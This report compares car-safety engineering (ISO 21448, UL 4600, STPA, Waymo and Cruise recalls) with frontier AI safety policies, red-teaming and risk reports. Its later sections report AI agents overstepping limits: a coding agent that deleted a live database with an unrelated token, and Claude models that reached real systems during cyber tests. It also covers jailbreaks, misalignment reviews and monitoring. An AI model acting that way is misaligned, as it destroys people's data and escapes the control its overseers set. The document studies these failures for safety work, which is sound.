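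The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 100 metres away. At 44 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 42 metres to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. Each change erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software couldn't detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

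In ISO 21448's terms, the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The main insufficiency was a gap in the specification, and the loss of tracking history made it worse. Uber had also weakened the remaining defences by programming a one-second delay before any hard braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, and by switching off the Volvo's own emergency brake. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that brake working. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

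The scenario was foreseeable. A list of driving conditions that included where people cross would have exposed the gap, and so would asking what happens when each assumption in the prediction software is false. Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 had been published yet, even as a draft, so the crash illustrates what the practices are for but is not evidence of whether they work. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, removed the delay and kept Volvo's automatic braking on afterward.

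### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her 20 feet (Quartz).

An engineering firm that Cruise hired found two insufficiencies behind the dragging. The software misread the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to move the car out of traffic. It also failed to detect the woman underneath, although her legs were visible to one camera. The triggering condition for this second failure was therefore a person trapped under a car that had already stopped.

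Few analysts would have predicted the whole sequence, but they could have identified the hazard without doing so. In a system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they would have asked when pulling over after a collision could be dangerous, and one obvious answer is when somebody is under the car. The case also shows that a fallback manoeuvre needs its own hazard analysis, since staying stopped would have been safer than pulling over.

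Road testing was unlikely to find the problem. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. Over that distance, the chance of at least one such collision is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one.

Cruise's handling of the aftermath did more damage to the company than the software did. Staff knew about the dragging before they met regulators the next day, but they didn't mention it and relied on a video that a poor internet connection kept interrupting. The Drive's *Waymo AVs recalled after hitting same truck two separate times within minutes* links the loss of Cruise's driverless permit to this withholding of evidence. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA. Monitoring after release worked internally, in that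 engineers had the recording within hours, but it failed as a check on the company because the regulator depended on Cruise for the facts.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest American robotaxi service whose mileage is public. It has recalled its software repeatedly, including in these six cases.

| Recall | Triggering condition | What the cars did | Remedy at the time |
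|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A pickup towed backwards at an angle | Mispredicted its movement and hit it | Software update |
| December 2025 | A school bus stopped with its signals on | Stopped or slowed, then drove on too early | Software update |
| May 2026 | A flooded lane on a faster road | Slowed down but didn't stop | No driving where floods were likely |
| July 2026 | A freeway construction zone | Entered it at speed | Software update |
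| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Entered them | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | A police officer's hand signals | Didn't stay stopped | Software update |

The towed pickup comes closest to a real surprise. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) reports that the tow truck was improperly driving straight in a turn lane. Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes, which illustrates why failures in a fleet with shared software aren't independent.

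The flood recall is the best example of a quick response. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a 40 mph road and drove into it at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that, on the same day, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, before it had a final fix. ISO 21448 recommends this kind of restriction when a developer can't yet remove an insufficiency. The scenario was foreseeable, but the system had no requirement to stop when it detected deep water.

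### School buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, so any scenario catalogue should include this case. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that waited for a school bus but then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo traces the failure to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and with the new predictions, a waiting car could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off.

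The insufficiency was a wrong priority that an update had activated. UL 4600 calls for new evidence for every claim about yielding when prediction changes. Repeating the school bus tests on the new release should have caught the problem, but only if the tests continued until the bus moved off rather than ending once the car had stopped.

Monitoring found the failure, though slowly. The first known event was on 22 September. Engineers investigated a rise in such events in October, and the first cars got a corrected version on 5 November, 44 days after the first event. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions. Media reports also prompted a federal investigation, which NHTSA opened on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

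The update didn't end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The human fallback failed this time, so fixing the prediction software could not have helped. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a further case on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concludes that the recall did not fully fix the problem. Austin's school district had earlier complained, in a letter quoted by GovTech, that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended".

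Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations in Austin that school year, the vast majority by people. But people also drive far more miles there than Waymo's cars do, so these counts don't show that Waymo's cars commit fewer violations per mile. And few people would accept a robotaxi that illegally passes school buses as often as an average driver does.

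### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars entered construction zones because they sometimes failed to recognise them and sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of them.

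Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the filing, though Fortune dates the return of freeway rides to late July. The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, again without collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

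Road works are a normal part of freeway driving, and road authorities plan many closures in advance. Waymo should have covered road works in its safety argument before it opened freeways to passengers, and should have tested the June update against a wide range of closures. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars wrongly enter no more than one in 1,000 closures, for example, would take about 3,000 representative closures without an error. The July filing doesn't state how many closures the cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't tell whether the update lowered the failure rate or how well Waymo had tested it.

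On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Besides the construction zones, it cited a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Nine days later it announced the two recalls described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). By the end of November it had no final remedy for the closed lanes. The ban stays until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

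### 271 million miles

Waymo's crash statistics look very different from its list of recalls. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human drivers' crashes in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
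| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's vehicles were in about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 predicted by the benchmark. Three crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with a predicted 58. Waymo counts all such crashes regardless of fault, using reports it must file by law.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, on any road except freeways, so it includes drunk drivers and old cars. Analysts weight the human crash rate towards the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and shows about the same reduction.

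Some limits matter more. The benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure is not evidence about the driving that California banned. The analysts couldn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo has also driven too little to show a difference in deaths alone, as expected from the RAND calculations. The total also combines many software versions. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Fortune that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the cars now on the road.

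The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. By city, the crash rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

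IIHS chose its own method but had to use Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Even so, its nearly identical figure for injuries is fairly strong evidence that the reduction on city streets is real. In a separate study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims over 25 million miles. It found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

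### A good average and recurring failures

The recalls are consistent with the statistics. None of the reported school bus or closed-lane incidents caused a collision, so they don't affect the crash rate. Even if a new kind of failure had caused ten extra injury crashes, Waymo's reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. Most of the benefit comes from ordinary situations. For example, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark.

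Fleet growth also makes failures more visible. A failure that occurs once every ten million miles will happen about five times a year in a fleet that drives a million miles a week, and about 21 times a year in one that drives four million. The public can therefore hear about more failures while the risk per mile stays the same or falls.

Not all of Waymo's failures were rare surprises. Koopman's argument about a heavy tail of hazards fits the towed pickup, but school buses, floods and road works were all predictable, and two of these problems returned after a recall. The standards already call for developers to test known scenarios, recheck them after an update and confirm that a fix works, so the weakness seems to lie in how thoroughly Waymo did this. A safety performance indicator that counts how often cars enter lanes they shouldn't can reveal that weakness before a car hits a construction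 worker.

### Did the standards make the difference?

Waymo's analysis and the IIHS study both compare one company's cars with human drivers, so neither isolates the effect of following a standard. Waymo says it uses its own safety framework and safety case to decide whether a release is ready, and treats the crash data as a later check on them. The good record is consistent with that process working, but it would look much the same if the process had contributed little.

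Several other causes are plausible. The cars have no human driver who might be drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit. They have many sensors, carry detailed maps and can get help from remote staff. Waymo also chooses where they drive, and its current cities get hardly any snow. Some cars travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure, although the similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests this effect is small.

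To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare companies that follow the standards closely with companies that don't, while allowing for differences in cars and routes. They can't do this at present because American companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless miles voluntarily. Outsiders therefore can't calculate crash rates for the others.

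## What do frontier AI developers and regulators already do?

Waymo's failures with school buses and floods are public partly because US law requires companies to report safety recalls. Developers of general-purpose AI face fewer outside rules and mostly follow safety policies they wrote themselves, although California and the European Union have begun to set requirements.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' claims about them.) Under most of the policies, the developer considers how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and works out what abilities the model would need. Those abilities become a capability threshold. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer has to add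 safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

Capability thresholds for frontier AI, like ISO 26262, call for stricter measures when the danger is worse. But an Automotive Safety Integrity Level depends on how bad the danger is, how often the situation arises and whether anyone can control it, while a capability threshold depends mostly on what the model can do.

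### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks model abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document relating its practice to the new legal requirements, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

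Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of its framework has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic counts the automated research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. If the effective scale of training normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed.

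All these thresholds depend on someone having thought of the danger. Google DeepMind derives its levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework therefore applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI has a second list, of research categories, for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria, but being on that list doesn't trigger the same safeguards, so a serious danger that nobody knows how to measure can stay outside the main process.

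### Testing the model and its safeguards

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, for biological weapons risks by studying how much the model helped novices, measuring how well it could automate work towards acquiring a pathogen, and giving it a public set of biology questions.

A weak test can make a model look safer than it is, so testers try to draw out its full abilities, for instance by giving it several attempts and counting the best one. METR found this intention in seven of the 12 policies, but developers don't always follow through. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's version history that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked such basic techniques.

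Developers also attack their own safeguards, a practice they call red-teaming. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer something its safeguards should block. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for each jailbreak they find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal in October by comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September.

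This comparison of two searches is the closest thing to a coverage measure in these companies' published practice. A search that finds more jailbreaks than hundreds of motivated people did is probably a good one. But like a count of known unsafe driving scenarios, the comparison doesn't measure how many jailbreaks both searches missed. It also covers only filters for chemical and biological weapons.

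### How much risk developers accept

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance. An outsider can't tell from OpenAI's wording which test results would count as a failure, as they could with a numerical acceptance criterion for a car.

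Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic now recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard if others don't. It still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close.

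In its regular risk reports, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It may base part of its argument on marginal risk, the danger its models add to what other companies' models already pose. Positive risk balance for cars also compares risks, but against human driving. A marginal-risk benchmark gets looser as competitors take more risks. Anthropic tries to limit this by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risks, and by requiring its board and an oversight trust to approve any report that relies heavily on the comparison.

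### The European Code and California's SB 53

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

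The chapter requires a more extensive search for other dangers than the company policies do. Signatories must follow a structured process to identify further risks, include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in their evaluations, and monitor models after release. These requirements resemble the search for unknown unsafe scenarios under ISO 21448, but the Code doesn't require signatories to argue that the risk from whatever the search missed is low enough.

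To decide what risk is acceptable, signatories define tiers for each danger. METR quotes the requirement that the tiers be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Signatories must also allow a safety margin and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. But the developer chooses the tiers and can define them by what a model can do, so a tier can be measurable even if nobody has estimated the probability of harm.

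California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law doesn't set those thresholds itself, but it makes a company's own commitments legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

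| | Unforeseen dangers | Coverage of tests | Acceptable residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Explains how it chose the dangers it assesses | No general measure | Benefits must justify the risk; no number |
| OpenAI | Keeps a research list beside its tracked dangers | No measure | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk; no number |
| Google DeepMind | Thresholds come from foreseeable paths to harm | No measure | A safety case review judges it; no number |
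| EU Code | Structured search, open-ended tests, monitoring | No measure | Tiers that the developer defines, with a margin |
| SB 53 | Definition covers only foreseeable risks | Silent | The developer's own thresholds |
| ISO 21448 | Requires an argument that risk from unknown scenarios is low enough | No measure | A criterion and a validation target that the developer justifies |

Car makers don't have a measure of total coverage or an official risk limit either. The larger difference is that only ISO 21448 requires an argument about dangers nobody has found.

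### Reporting incidents

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Code's deadlines for a first report include two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

These definitions can miss early warnings. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so it may not have required a report. In car safety, these would be near misses, which a safety performance indicator is supposed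 to count.

Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The search had a familiar weakness, since someone had to decide in advance where the problem could occur. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

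### Safety cases reach frontier AI

The safety case, the structured argument that UL 4600 requires for cars, entered the frontier AI field in 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposed four kinds of argument: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, examined how companies and governments could use such arguments. Both papers cited the record of safety cases in older industries. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, set up a research programme on safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their policies.

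The first of Clymer's four arguments is the simplest. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for using it to argue that a model's abilities don't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The template breaks this claim down in steps. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Step | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Describe who might attack, how and whom | A small criminal group uses the model to break into a water company | Nobody thought of another kind of attacker |
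| Choose test tasks that stand for parts of the attack | Find and exploit a flaw in a copy of the company's software | The real attack doesn't need that skill |
| Decide how to run the tests | Give the model hacking tools and 50 attempts | A criminal would have better tools or more attempts |
| Connect the results to the claim | The model fails every time, so it can't give the group enough help | The model could do the task but didn't in the test |

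The arithmetic from test drives applies here too. After 50 independent failures, the model's success rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a criminal who made 100 attempts would have a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once. Finding that the model comes nowhere near succeeding at much easier tasks would be stronger evidence than 50 failures at the hard one.

The argument from inability needs no evidence about a model's intentions or safeguards, which makes it attractive for weak models, but it stops working once a model has the relevant ability. Some Claude models have broken into real systems, so Anthropic can't use this argument for cyberattacks and has to argue from their safeguards or trustworthiness instead.

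### Arguing for safety after the model is built

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this whole line of work from the standpoint of safety engineering. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case at the design stage and update it until the system is retired. Frontier AI developers mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no serious enough problems. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

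Current practice lacks hazard analysis, in which an engineer lists the ways a planned model could cause harm, decides which to eliminate and which to reduce, and records who accepted the remaining risk. For biological weapons, a developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and then add further guardrails because refusal training is imperfect. Each decision would leave evidence for the safety case. If the analysis begins after training, the developer can no longer choose different training data.

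Feakins and colleagues also question the narrow focus on catastrophe, for which Clymer's group set a threshold of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified model goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold. A car maker would want to know about the bad specification much earlier. Feakins and colleagues find a more specific flaw in the cyber template, which gives evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

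These criticisms seem largely right, but recent practice has answered part of them. The criticised policies predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Under the new version, risk reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and discuss the processes that trained them. The aircraft analogy is also limited, because engineers understand how a thicker spar strengthens a wing, but nobody can predict as reliably how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour. Evidence about good development decisions is therefore weaker for learned components.

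The remedy Feakins and colleagues propose is hard to apply to the worst outcomes. If the severity of human extinction is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so the usual method of multiplying probability by severity can't rank the options. They suggest reducing the risk as far as reasonably practicable. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so somebody still has to limit the severity or choose an acceptable probability.

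In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a different objection, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's judgement. He argued that developers should instead concentrate on collecting evidence and publish risk reports. His objection is close to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so the objection applies to cases that merely confirm a decision.

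The reply is a fair description of good practice, but established industries also produce bad safety cases, as the Nimrod's shows. One clear advantage of a risk report is that its authors can conclude that the risk is high and still have done their job. A company might not publish that conclusion about its own model, which is a reason to want outside reviewers.

### METR's review of a risk report

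*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

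The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. Another is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which is the nearest equivalent to an argument about unknown unsafe scenarios. One supporting claim is based on experience with earlier models. This evidence is relevant but needs care, because a long record without accidents also reassured the people responsible for the Nimrod.

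In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

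Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

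Limited capability can support the conclusion even if the other claims are weak, because bad goals matter less in a model that can't carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. Evidence about a model's goals is harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models grow. METR's agreement therefore applies to a particular set of models in July and gives little reassurance about their successors.

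METR had much better access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

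Outside review can also change a report. METR (2026) examined the automated research section of the February report, found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. But METR can only publish its disagreement, whereas an authority applying UN Regulation No. 185 can refuse to approve a car. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

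## Which practices can general-purpose AI oversight reuse?

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent (a language model that runs commands as well as writing code) deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an unrelated access token that worked for every operation on Railway and used it to delete the database and its backups within nine seconds.

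The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway eventually restored the data.

The token was valid and Railway's software carried out the command it received, so nothing malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262. The accident is therefore a good test of the methods car makers developed for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

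### Recording the trigger and the insufficiency

An engineer following ISO 21448 would separate the condition that triggered the accident from the weakness it exposed. A record for PocketOS might look like this.

| Entry | PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Mismatched credentials during a staging task |
| Functional insufficiency | The agent treats deletion as a repair and doesn't ask first |
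| Hazardous behaviour | It deletes a volume that holds live data |
| Contributing factors | A token with unlimited authority, no confirmation step, backups on the same volume |
| Harm | A 30-hour outage for PocketOS and its customers |

The record is more useful when it can be compared with others. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one, and backups recovered only part of the lost data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that mishandled junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere look local.

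The three triggers have little in common, so training an agent to handle credential errors would probably not have prevented the other two accidents. A delay before any deletion becomes final would have helped in all three. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for some deletions and extended it after the accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

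The "functional insufficiency" entry needs the most adapting. Engineers can use physics to explain why a camera fails in low sun, but "the agent treats deletion as a repair" may only restate what happened. To check whether it describes a real weakness, a developer could vary the trigger, for example with an expired password or a full disk, and see whether the agent still deletes things. If it doesn't, the developer needs a better explanation.

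*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 170 failures of AI agents in simulated tasks in much this way. For each failure, it recorded the triggering context, the first unsafe decision, the limit the agent crossed and a safe alternative. The most common main cause was weak reasoning about authority (48 cases), followed by giving in to pressure (40). In 93 cases the agent took its first unsafe step within its first two turns, so a check on the final answer would often have come too late.

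One of their records also shows that whether a run counts as a failure depends on how hazardous behaviour is defined. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash had to list old files that might be worth deleting. The simulated user then told it to remove the largest batch and not to get stuck on confirming each item, and it did. The test counted this as unsafe because the agent's rules required explicit confirmation of the exact files, though the user had arguably given permission. ISO 21448 doesn't settle such disputes, so a deployer (a company that uses the model) has to write its own definition before it can count failures. It can then start keeping these records, since they require only the agent's logs.

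### STPA for a model and the people around it

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can cover the people and companies around a model as well as the model itself. Analysts would find that a command to delete a volume is dangerous if the volume holds live data or a backup hasn't finished. They would analyze commands that people give in the same way. Issuing a token is dangerous if the token can do more than the task requires, and the agent couldn't have deleted the PocketOS database without such a token.

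*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA before any accident, to a hypothetical language-model agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. Mylius mapped the commands that pass between the agent, its monitors, a human auditor and the teams in charge, then asked how each command could become unsafe. The examples include a team that shuts the agent down too late and an auditor who approves harmful work.

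Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. That is plausible, but the demonstration follows only one of 18 hazards and four unsafe actions, and it doesn't compare STPA with an ordinary expert workshop on the same system. The most concrete result Mylius reports is from Google and concerns the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google estimates that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

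One team has also applied STPA to narrower AI, specifically a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and face recognition in criminal justice (cited in Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). In both cases, the team found previously unrecognised hazards arising from how people and institutions used the systems. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA into a guideline for AI and finds that it can reveal sources of harm during development as well as operation.

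The main obstacle to using STPA is the labour. A company that changes its agents every few weeks can't spend five months on each analysis, so researchers are trying to hand part of the work to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that does this and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it found include unlogged model calls, tampered system descriptions that steer the analysis, and reports released with unresolved errors. A company can use STPA now, and would do best to start by analysing one serious loss, such as the deletion of customer data.

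### When to stop red-teaming

A red team could use Good–Turing estimation to decide when to stop testing. If 30 of the 200 failures it has found are the only ones of their type, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 15%. The team could decide in advance to continue until this estimate stays below 5% for two rounds.

For a test car, this figure helps predict performance in future traffic because the car drives in ordinary traffic. A red team, however, chooses its attacks and tends to repeat whatever worked. If everybody uses the same trick, the rate of new failure types falls while the model remains just as weak. The figure therefore shows when one way of searching has stopped turning up new types. A sensible rule would require the team to bring in people with different methods before stopping, and to continue if the rate jumps. It would also count severe failures separately,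 because hundreds of rude answers could otherwise hide a few dangerous ones.

No frontier developer appears to have published such a stopping rule. Anthropic's comparison of its automated jailbreak search with a bug bounty comes closest. A company with similar records could easily calculate the rate from them. The rate would be useful for showing that the search should continue, but it would be weak evidence that the search can end.

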